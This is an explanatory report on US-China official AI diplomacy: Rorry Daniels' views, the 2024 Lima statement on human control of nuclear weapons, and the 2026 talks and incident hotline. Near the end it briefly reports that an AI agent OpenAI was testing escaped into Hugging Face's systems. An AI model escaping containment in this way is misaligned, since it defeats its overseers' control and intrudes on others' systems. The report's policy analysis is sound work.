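# Rorry Daniels on official US-China AI talks and human control of nuclear weapons

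## Who is Rorry Daniels, and how did the official AI talks begin?

Rorry Daniels is a specialist in US-China relations and was for several years the managing director of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank within the nonprofit Asia Society. Most of Daniels' work is about which officials from the two governments meet, how often, and whether the meetings produce results. Artificial intelligence (AI) became part of US-China diplomacy on 15 November 2023, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on it. Officials held one round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In November 2024, Semafor reported, the two presidents agreed not to give AI control over nuclear weapons. After a summit in May 2026, the governments announced new AI talks, which the newsletter aisafetychina has covered.

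Before joining the Asia Society, Daniels spent more than a decade organising unofficial meetings on US-China relations, Taiwan and the North Korean nuclear programme at the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, according to the biography printed with Daniels' *US-China in 2024* (2024). Daniels also audited the process and outcomes of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the regular high-level meetings of the Obama years, according to the National Committee on North Korea's undated profile, *Rorry Daniels*. That audit bears directly on the AI talks because they are also an official dialogue between the two governments.

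Daniels speaks Mandarin, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Rorry Daniels*, and hosted the Asia Society Policy Institute's podcast, *Asia Inside Out*. The podcast's episode list places Daniels' final episode as host just after one dated 9 February 2026, and still describes Daniels as managing director. No later position was found. Several episodes were about AI, with guests from Google, the United Nations University and AI Singapore, but the questions Daniels asked as host are poor evidence of Daniels' own views.

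### Official talks, Track II and readouts

Diplomats classify meetings by who attends. Official talks, or Track I, are between serving government officials who speak for their states. In a Track II dialogue, scholars, retired officers and other experts represent only themselves. DefenseScoop (2024) made the same distinction in its report on a closed-door US-China meeting about AI in Thailand. A "track 1.5" dialogue includes both officials and outsiders. The Asia Society (2024) hosted one in New York on 8 January 2024 with a delegation of Chinese party and government officials led by Liu Jianchao, the minister who ran the Communist Party's International Department.

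Only official talks can commit a government to anything, but Track II talks have other uses. Participants can try out an idea before their governments have settled on a position, which is how Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) explains the value of its own long-running AI dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Governments also use unofficial visitors to sound out the other side. The Wire China (2024) described half a dozen very senior retired American officers who met Chinese counterparts in Beijing about a week before Woodside, with questions that Pentagon and White House officials had asked them to raise. Some Track II discussions are also educational. Daniels told Minhas, an editor at the magazine Global Village Space, about bringing Henry Kissinger into one roughly ten years earlier. When a participant asked what to study for a career in US-China relations, Kissinger recommended classical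 Chinese literature because it does not change from day to day.

After an official meeting, each government usually publishes a readout, its own summary of what happened. Readouts are useful but partial sources, because officials write them for their own public and choose what to include. When the talks are closed, comparing the two readouts is often the best an outsider can do.

### Daniels' case for official dialogue

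Daniels' public statements during the AI talks were mostly about the US-China relationship as a whole. They include two interviews shortly after Woodside, an article in March 2024, a contribution to an expert round-up six days before Geneva, remarks to the Financial Times and a long interview in late summer 2024, and social media posts that December. No statement by Daniels assessing the official AI talks has been found.

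Daniels makes the general argument for talks most fully in the long interview, which appeared in the September 2024 digest of China-US Focus (2024), a publication of the China-United States Exchange Foundation. Daniels gave the interview the week Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was holding talks with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. "Diplomacy is not appeasement," Daniels said, and agreeing to talk concedes nothing about who is right. Officials talk to learn the other side's priorities and intentions, then check what they have heard against what the other country does. If they stop talking, both governments plan around their worst fears, and the relationship can run out of control. Daniels said regular senior meetings also help the US government consolidate its view of what it wants from China.

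Daniels thinks neither government can fix the problems in the relationship alone, so both should treat them as shared. Climate change is the easy case, but Daniels extended the idea to matters on which the two governments disagree, naming technology development and industrial overcapacity (factories that turn out more than markets can absorb). Daniels said, "If it's a problem for one side, it's a problem for both sides." The interview comes no closer to AI than this. It suggests that Daniels would favour talks on a contested technology, but not what the talks should cover or whom the governments should send.

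Republicans in Congress objected to Biden's approach at the time. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House committee on China, called it "zombie engagement", meaning meetings that continue out of habit. In the same interview, Daniels recalled that the two governments went from hundreds of channels to four when the Trump administration took office in 2017, and credited Biden with reopening some of them. These figures don't fully answer Gallagher's criticism, because the number of channels is a weak measure of what they achieve. The AI channel, for example, would count as one, but it produced only a single meeting.

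### Woodside, November 2023

Sullivan and Wang discussed setting up an AI dialogue in Malta in September 2023, two months before the summit, according to *The inside story of the secret backchannel between the US and China* (Sevastopulo, 2024), a Financial Times reconstruction based on interviews with officials of both countries. They had been meeting quietly since May, first in Vienna. The dialogue was part of a package that also included renewed contact between the two militaries, and a trade in which the US would lift sanctions on a Chinese forensic institute while China cracked down on exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

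Daniels told the newspaper that this channel, which helped to produce the AI talks, was very successful at "short-term stabilisation, communicating red lines" and at warning the other side of actions it might find damaging. In Daniels's view, however, it was not yet building political support in either country for a less confrontational relationship.

Biden and Xi then met for four hours at Woodside, and their governments described the AI agreement differently. In the American readout, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) quoted, the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the governments. Carnegie judged the Chinese text vaguer because it listed AI beside counter-narcotics and other fields for cooperation. The Chinese side did not specify the dialogue's purpose, but it did confirm that Xi had agreed to one. The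 Associated Press (2023), working from a statement by the state broadcaster, reported that he agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

The same Chinese statement ranked Taiwan and US restrictions on Chinese firms and products as the most important issues of the day. Xi complained about export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and related technology to China. He said that suppressing China's technology deprived the Chinese people of their right to development, and he asked Biden to lift unilateral sanctions. The American sentence on AI was about dangerous systems, while the Chinese leadership's concern about technology was largely about access to it. Neither text made clear which subject the officials would discuss. Carnegie called the agreement modest and noted that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear.

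Daniels' first interview after the summit was with CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, which published it on 19 November as Bhaya's *Xi-Biden meet sends a clear message* (2023). Daniels called the results "quite positive" and named progress on fentanyl and the return of military contacts. In the interview with Minhas a couple of weeks later, Daniels added a third gain, reassurances about the use of force in the Taiwan Strait. Daniels' published answers don't mention the AI dialogue in either interview. The omission may mean little, because CGTN printed edited excerpts and Minhas's question had already mentioned fentanyl and military cooperation. A senior US official also ranked fentanyl as the most important agreement of the day, so Daniels' emphasis was close to the administration's.

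Daniels stressed the follow-through to the summit, which had opened channels that could sustain the relationship through a year of elections in Taiwan and the United States. Daniels had made a similar point in an article about the presidents' previous meeting, in Bali in November 2022. According to the article's summary on the South China Morning Post's *Rorry Daniels* page, "the real work" belonged to the representatives of each side. On AI, that work fell to the officials who went to Geneva.

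### Geneva, May 2024

Arranging the talks took six months. Sullivan and Wang met again in Bangkok in January 2024, and the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) recorded that they discussed next steps towards an AI dialogue in the spring. According to Sevastopulo's interviews, Wang came to talk about Taiwan and the overlap between economics, technology and security, and insisted that American export controls were meant to contain China's economic rise. Sullivan answered that China should look at its own policies. One US official said afterwards that the Chinese "do not accept the underlying premise" of treating technology as a security matter.

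The meeting took place on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Afterwards the White House said its side had raised concerns about the "misuse" of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions and pressure on China in AI. Both governments described the exchange as constructive.

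The job titles suggest a problem that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) spelled out two years later. The Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts. A specialist who wants to discuss how to test a dangerous model will learn little from a diplomat who has come to discuss sanctions. Carnegie judged that the meeting produced no meaningful progress.

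The two governments issued no joint statement. They had not planned to negotiate one, and American officials had told reporters beforehand that US technology policy was not up for negotiation. A joint statement would have been hard to write even if they had tried, because the Chinese delegation's main point was the restrictions, which the Americans had just taken off the agenda. This is an inference from the two positions, but it is consistent with what each government published.

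That month, the United States also presented a new international strategy for cyberspace and digital policy, whose intended partners plainly did not include China. Secretary of State Antony Blinken introduced it at a conference in San Francisco. According to a commentary on China-US Focus, its organising idea was "digital solidarity" among allies, companies and civic groups that share American values.

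In a March 2024 article, Daniels wrote that breakthroughs were unlikely and that the test for the year was whether the two sides could "manage differences quietly and directly" under political scrutiny. Moving large bureaucracies into cooperative habits takes time and attention, and it carries a risk, because officials who see hard-won progress wrecked by a new incident may end up more bitter than before. Daniels did not apply this test to Geneva in any statement found so far. By that standard the talks were a limited pass, since the officials met, aired their complaints and caused no new crisis, but they failed as the start on AI safety that the White House had announced at Woodside. Daniels also contributed to *In Brief* (Meisel, Studeman and colleagues, 2024), on whether the relationship was heading for détente or escalation, which the site War on the Rocks published for its members on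 8 May.

### Why there was no second round under Biden

The officials did not meet again after Geneva, though Biden had eight months left in office. The mismatch between the delegations explains a poor first meeting better than it explains the lack of a second, because either government could easily have changed its team.

The American election alone cannot have stopped the AI group, because other groups met that year. It does look like a more natural explanation, and people expected it to get in the way. Collin Meisel, a forecaster at the University of Denver, wrote in the War on the Rocks round-up that Biden had little incentive to improve ties before the vote, because opponents would call it softness. Daniels saw the same danger in March, when the article warned that the campaigns would offer chances to attack dialogue as weakness. But Daniels had also told CGTN that the administration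 had deliberately chosen to defend a stable relationship through the election, and this seems to be roughly what happened. That December, Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies wrote in *Trump's Return Scrambles Outlook* (2024) that cabinet officials and the working groups had met in earnest and produced outcomes, and that electoral politics "did not materially impinge on ties". The election may still have shortened the calendar. Semafor noted that by mid-November CNN was reading Xi's remarks as a sign that China had begun to look past Biden to Donald Trump.

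The evidence is better for the export controls. At the start of the year, Gupta observed in *US-China Effort to Set 'Guardrails' Back on Track for Now* (2024) that Woodside had done nothing to turn the two countries away from "selective decoupling" in advanced technologies, including AI, and that they had doubled down on trade controls. Xi raised the controls at Woodside, Wang did so in Bangkok, and Yang's delegation raised American restrictions in Geneva, but the Americans refused throughout to bargain over them.

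The controls angered the Chinese government all year and the other working groups met anyway, which counts against this explanation. But officials can spend a day on fentanyl without mentioning chips, and they can hardly do that with AI, because the controls restrict the hardware developers need to build the systems under discussion. On this reading, the Chinese side thought a meeting on AI risk that excluded the controls left out half the subject, while the American side thought including them would make it a trade negotiation. The mismatched delegations would then be a result of that disagreement, with each government sending people suited to the conversation it wanted. This is a reconstruction from what officials said before and after Geneva, and an insider's account could still overturn it, but it would explain why the AI talks stalled while the counter-narcotics talks did not.

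If it is right, a new president would not remove the obstacle. Daniels said in the China-US Focus interview that Trump and Biden had identified similar problems with China, including competition in technology, and that their tactics overlapped on tariffs and export controls. But Daniels expected less diplomacy under Trump, with China policy coming from the top. After the election, Daniels wrote on Bluesky on 12 December 2024 that Xi and Trump needed to meet early because "no other channel will be authoritative enough for either side", a problem for anyone hoping to revive a working-level channel.

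## What did the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons commit the two sides to?

The AI officials never met again under Biden, but he and Xi produced one result on AI before he left office. They met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump's election, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Each government's readout of the meeting recorded "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This phrase is the core of the human control statement, and neither readout adds a definition or a procedure.

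### The wording in the two readouts

In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed" the need for human control. In the Chinese foreign ministry's English text, which appears beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, they "stressed" it. The sentences are otherwise identical, unlike the two governments' statements on AI from Woodside. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* that the same sentence in two readouts counts as a win in US-China arms control.

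The lines around that sentence differ between the two texts. The American text says the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety. The Chinese text says they affirmed international cooperation and "AI for good", and mentions neither risks nor safety at that point. The American text also says both leaders stressed that military AI calls for prudence and responsibility. The Chinese text has no such line, so the nuclear sentence is the only one about military AI that appears in both.

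Neither version of the sentence mentions AI. Readers take it to be about machines because both governments put it in their paragraph on AI. The sentence also doesn't specify what either government will do. By affirming a need, the two presidents stated a shared opinion and left each government to decide what follows from it.

### How China came to say it

The idea started in Washington in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, suggested that the government adopt such a policy. He told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found this odd, since nobody was proposing the opposite. The policy went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy. It committed the United States to keeping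 a person involved, or "in the loop", in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year.

China and Russia had not matched the three Western declarations that humans, not AI, would control nuclear weapons. On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva meeting, the State Department official Paul Dean publicly urged them to do so, according to OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (2024). In June, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, who had co-led the American team in Geneva, said China had rejected limits there on AI in its nuclear forces. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported instead that the Geneva talks probably had not covered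 nuclear decisions. Chhabra's presence at the talks favours the first account, but the newspaper paraphrased his remark about China and quoted him directly only on the American position.

In Lima that autumn, a reporter reminded Jake Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a declaration from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also described months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. Asked what had changed, Sullivan said that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one, and left the reporters "to fill in the gaps" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

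The sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan (2026) in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Sullivan gave two reasons for China's hesitation. Chinese officials are sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it with the United States would visibly separate China from Russia. This is one side's account, and it explains China's hesitation better than its eventual agreement. Softer wording may have helped secure that agreement. Vaddi called the 2024 sentence "much simpler" and less expansive than the American policy.

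Sullivan's dates also show that the negotiation over nuclear weapons began before the Geneva dialogue, so the dialogue does not deserve all the credit for the agreement, though it may have been a stage in the negotiation. The newsletter aisafetychina wrote that the dialogue "produced" the agreement. But a negotiation that took more than a year must have begun before Woodside, and Vaddi's estimate of a couple of years puts the start even earlier. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) was already reporting signs that China might renounce AI command of nuclear weapons.

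Brookings claims instead that its Track II dialogue with Tsinghua University laid the groundwork. This is plausible, since such talks are meant to try out formulas early. Experts elsewhere were working on the same idea. Six months before Lima, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a report on the five recognised nuclear powers, recommended that official bilateral talks concentrate on human control and that Track II meetings work on the technical means of assuring it. Still, Brookings is judging its own project. McGuire and Vaddi trace the American policy to the commission and the White House, and Sullivan's essay praises Track II talks in general without crediting this one. If the dialogue made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, and no Chinese official has publicly confirmed that.

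### From a missile warning to an order

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, advise leaders, and authorise and transmit a nuclear order. Specialists often write NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. The system must ensure that the weapons always work when the leader orders their use and never go off otherwise, and these two requirements conflict.

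Suppose an American satellite detects what looks like a missile launch on the other side of the Pacific. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so the steps below must take less time than that. Most of the possible uses of AI come from Vaddi and McGuire's conversation on ChinaTalk.

1. Sensors detect something. Satellites see the heat of a rocket engine, and ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later. AI could pull a faint signal out of noisy data sooner, which might give the president more time. The statement does not mention this step.
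2. Officers analyse the signal. They have to judge whether it is an attack, a test or a fault, how many missiles there are and where they are heading. AI could combine the sensor data with intelligence reports very quickly, but an adversary could also try to plant false information in it. The statement does not mention this step either.
3. Advisers brief the president, who can strike at once, ride out the attack or do something else. AI could recommend options, or flag targets that other weapons have already destroyed. Here too the statement is silent.
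4. The president decides. This is the step the statement covers.
5. The military confirms that the order is genuine and sends it to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos, who carry it out. Vaddi can imagine autonomous weapons, perhaps thirty years from now, that find their own targets after the president has approved a general plan. It is unclear whether "the decision to use" reaches this far.

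China publishes much less about its chain of command than the United States does, but any nuclear power that responds to warnings needs some process for getting from sensor data to an order.

The steps before the decision matter because a leader with a few minutes to choose depends almost entirely on the system's output. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. His job was part of the analysis step, and a government could replace everyone in that job with software and still comply with the statement, as long as a human leader gave the final order. Vaddi responds to such stories that nuclear states have since built systems that do not leave one person in that position. That makes a repeat less likely, but the statement still doesn't cover the analysis step.

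### What the statement leaves open

The United States left early warning and advice out of the statement at least partly on purpose. McGuire called it "profoundly wrong" to summarise the policy as no AI in NC3, because AI will be very useful for detection and warning, and only the decision itself must stay with the president. According to Vaddi, Congress has also used the annual defence authorisation act to promote AI for combining sensor and intelligence data, while telling the Pentagon not to add risk to its strategic forces. The United States is making these choices now, as it modernises its whole command system. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) says this programme has had less scrutiny than the new missiles and bombers.

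The 2022 American policy also requires a human in the loop for actions that inform the president's decision, which the Lima sentence does not. Some later descriptions make the Lima sentence sound broader than it is. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cited it as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never supplant human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of nuclear launches, but the readouts don't mention execution.

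AI advice could influence a decision that formally remains human. McGuire cited recent studies in which AI systems playing war games resorted to nuclear weapons substantially more often than people did. Vaddi cautioned that the result depends on what a game is designed to test, since some games are meant to explore what happens after a nuclear strike and so need one to occur. Even so, a president who approves the first option on a machine's list has kept control in the statement's sense, though it is questionable how much control that is.

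The word "control" has no agreed meaning. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, surveyed AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States. It treated "meaningful control", "human judgement" and "human control" as separate terms, and because official positions were unclear, it had to work out how they were applied largely from technical, media and industry reports. Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for automated retaliation, is a hard case. If a leader switches on such a system during a crisis and it later launches by itself, a human made a decision, but hours before and without knowing the facts. The Lima sentence doesn't settle whether that counts as human control, or what happens after the first strike, when McGuire expects commanders to delegate many decisions, possibly some of them to AI.

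Neither government can check what the other is doing. Missiles and warheads have signatures that an inspector or a satellite can detect, as Sullivan noted, but it is far harder to count algorithms or discover everything one can do. Both militaries also keep their use of AI secret. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) described both countries as opaque about AI's role in their nuclear command systems. The readouts provide for no inspections, information exchange or complaints procedure.

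The statement doesn't create a legal obligation either. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the American readout would present it as an agreement, but the published text says "affirmed". Vaddi, whose government had sought the statement for years, said "I wouldn't call it an agreement" and described it only as evidence that the two countries share the same intent. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, similarly read it as a declaration of parallel policies, not a formal agreement. On that reading, either government could change its policy without breaking a promise to the other. MacCarthy and Schonander don't regard the informality as a defect, since they want the new AI talks to avoid an arms-control-style deal too.

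The parallel-policies reading best fits the texts and what happened on the American side, where the commitment has continued under a new president without depending on the statement. Sullivan said in Lima that the incoming administration had given no assurances about it. But Vaddi reports that a Pentagon spokesman has since confirmed that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also reports that Congress has called for positive human action in carrying out such decisions, which goes further than the sentence Biden and Xi approved. China has no comparable public record of its policy, so outsiders have little evidence of it beyond that sentence.

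### Did it cost either side anything?

Sceptics can draw almost all of their case from the people who negotiated the statement. The United States gave nothing up, because it had already held the policy for two years. Sullivan said on the day that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and later conceded that the sentence might look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit". McGuire said that automating the decision to use nuclear weapons would add a great deal of risk for very little benefit, because the United States trusts its forces to obey a president's order and has planned for the loss of its leaders. There is no public evidence that China planned to automate the decision either.

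The statement can be defended as a diplomatic concession by China. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before, and McGuire said its officials are rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. If Sullivan is right about Russia, China also accepted some awkwardness with its closest partner. Sullivan's larger argument was that two nuclear powers that lead the world in AI are in danger in the long term if they cannot agree on anything in either field, so they should start with a basic principle and build on it.

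The two governments held no formal talks on AI risk in the eighteen months after the Lima meeting, according to aisafetychina. Their teams took up AI again only in 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports exchanges that September. No public evidence shows that the sentence on nuclear weapons helped bring these exchanges about.

A promise that is easy to keep now may also become harder to keep. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, suggested to Vaddi that within five or ten years AI might gather intelligence and choose targets better than a tired young analyst, though its adoption would depend on legislation. Vaddi thought this was probably right, but said that using a nuclear weapon is a political decision, which depends on a president's judgement of how an enemy and the public will react. If both are right, the statement covers the step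 where the case for human control is strongest, but not analysis and targeting, where the case for using AI will be stronger.

### Daniels and the statement

There is no known assessment of the human control statement by Rorry Daniels. Daniels' Bluesky posts from the weeks after Lima are about Taiwan and the coming relationship between Xi and Trump, and the Asia Society Policy Institute's podcast list does not describe any of Daniels' AI episodes as covering the statement. It is therefore unknown whether Daniels would agree with Sullivan, the sceptics, or MacCarthy and Schonander.

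*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written for Daniels' organisation, Asia Society, ahead of the new round of talks, calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI the two governments have reached. It also warns that they are trying to put guardrails around AI without the bureaucratic machinery to develop agreements and carry them out. This concern resembles Daniels' long-standing interest in what happens after summits, but the paper is not evidence of what Daniels thinks about the statement.

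## What next steps were proposed, and which have been taken?

Rorry Daniels is not known to have published a list of achievable next steps or commented on the AI talks of 2026. The proposals come from others, mainly former American officials, AI policy researchers and Chinese commentators. Most of them wrote after Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks. Nearly all want the governments to meet, but they disagree about what officials can usefully discuss and whether American chips should be part of a bargain.

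MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of interest to 7 April 2026. That day the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software weaknesses, and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic set up a project to help selected organisations protect their systems, none of them Chinese. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

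### What veterans of the talks thought feasible

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research group GovAI, polled thirteen people for an article that ChinaTalk published shortly before the September 2026 summit. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six were participants in Track II work on AI safety. Each gave twelve possible topics for government talks two scores from 1 to 5, one for feasibility (the chance of meaningful progress) and one for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

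Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they differed on whether it could happen. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility, which presumably means above the middle of the scale. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed on a sentence. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, the freely shared code that companies in both countries rely on. Kimmel thought a statement of principles might help there, but warned that the work itself requires close cooperation. The Track II participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

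Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that AI helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

The article's text gives no average scores for these topics and does not name the one that came last.

Thirteen respondents is a very small sample. If one of the seven officials had changed a score by two points, the officials' average would have shifted by almost 0.3. Kimmel found the respondents through professional contacts and, for the Track II group, referrals. The officials were all American, so their feasibility scores partly reflect guesses about what China would accept. Still, they are probably better judges of what governments can manage, while the Track II group probably knows more about the technology.

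Kimmel's examples of earlier failures help explain the officials' caution. China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues, and talks on climate change, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the promise did not last.

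Kimmel would therefore start with a working group on the first three of the four leading topics. Officials would begin by sharing information they lose little by disclosing, then move towards technical and political cooperation. Kimmel considers this feasible because specialists can discuss these threats in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. But a group focused on terrorists and pathogens would not restrain either government's own use of AI. The two sides may also mean different things by "safety" or "controllable", which can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's technology from foreigners.

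### Should chips be part of a bargain?

In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander proposed that technical experts from government agencies meet regularly, a more modest step than negotiation. The experts would compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the dangers they find. At first they would cover only hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Each side would take whatever precautions it thought sensible, without trading concessions, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel".

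This is feasible mainly because it would commit the governments to so little, with no inspections or treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides trust each other more. They would also exclude export controls, Chinese access to restricted American models, and any pressure on China to stop publishing its models for anyone to download.

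The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement in May that the talks should keep powerful models away from non-state actors. A terrorist group can download an open model as easily as a university can, and restricting open models would be the most direct way to prevent that. MacCarthy and Schonander want joint work on making open models more secure, but they acknowledge that this is an unsolved technical problem. They also expect, probably correctly, that China would see any demand for restrictions as an attempt to hold back its industry.

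Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who had worked on the nuclear policy, thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it close the gap in AI, the news site Domino Theory reported in May. The Chinese delegation in Geneva had already tried to reverse American limits on technology transfers, according to China-US Focus. McGuire would combine a targeted safety dialogue with tighter export controls. He thinks a larger lead would let the United States write the AI rules it considers best and then push China to adopt them.

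McGuire and the two Brookings writers, MacCarthy and Schonander, all think export controls and safety talks can coexist. The Brookings writers quote McGuire as saying that the dialogue should "not cover export controls". They disagree with him about the purpose of the talks. McGuire wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn the dialogue into arms control. Another difficulty with his plan is that China would be accepting limits from a rival that was openly trying to increase its lead.

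Others doubt that the two subjects can be kept separate. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, wrote in his newsletter that technical dialogue becomes harder when Americans publicly describe Chinese progress as the product of loopholes and theft. He was responding to a policy memo in which Anthropic argued for tighter controls. Anthropic reasoned that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out products with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate. According to Domino Theory, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations called the controls "an act of aggression" that had failed to stop China from building powerful AI, and suggested that the United States consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact.

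The choice between these positions depends largely on what the Chinese government wants from the talks. If it mostly wants chips, a technical exchange offers it little and may stall as the Geneva talks did. If it also fears accidents and misuse, the exchange could be worth having without any concession. There is some evidence of such fears. According to aisafetychina, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said before the May summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Such remarks are easy to make, though, and don't show what Chinese negotiators would accept.

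### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

The official AI talks had been dormant for two years when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Bessent announced during the summit that the two countries would start talking about AI. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue", The Standard reported. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, found that the announcement came with no joint statement, specific project or new rules.

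In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American delegation to the talks in September, but the governments still had not settled the dates, participants or agenda. Meanwhile, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials argued the talks would serve US interests by providing valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

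The two teams discussed AI in September, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, held in the United States. China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Kimmel had argued that export controls belonged in the economic channels, where officials already discussed them, and now the AI talks were in an economic channel too. This may have made the talks easier to hold, because Chinese officials could complain about chips under a different agenda item. It also makes it easier to exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on the other, which McGuire and the Brookings writers wanted to prevent. No public evidence shows that anyone offered such an exchange in September.

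Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published a summary of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to the summaries, the two governments had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would set up a communication channel for incidents. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the White House said the presidents had agreed on that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

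Daniels wrote in December 2024 that only the channel between Xi and Trump would have enough authority. The order of events fits that prediction, since the presidents met in May and their officials began talking four months later.

### An incident channel without published rules

Bessent had announced the channel a few days before the state visit. In a television interview reported in ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed to open a hotline, or "incident line", for AI security incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he described it as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A warning could give the other government time to protect its networks and stop it from mistaking an accident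 for an attack.

An AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, cites the incident as a reason for sustained communication. Officials still have much to decide, including whether the American government would have to tell China about another such incident even if it affected no Chinese systems. The government might not know the facts for days, and the company might not want a foreign government to learn how its agent escaped.

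Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised some of the most specific questions. It spoke to people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account said officials should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. The account also proposed a broader discussion of AI governance in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

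In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren proposed a permanent body for this work, modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that such forums last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. A standing group could work out reporting rules before a crisis, but it could not guarantee that anyone would follow them. The suspensions of 2022 also suggest that a dispute over Taiwan could disrupt even a narrow forum.

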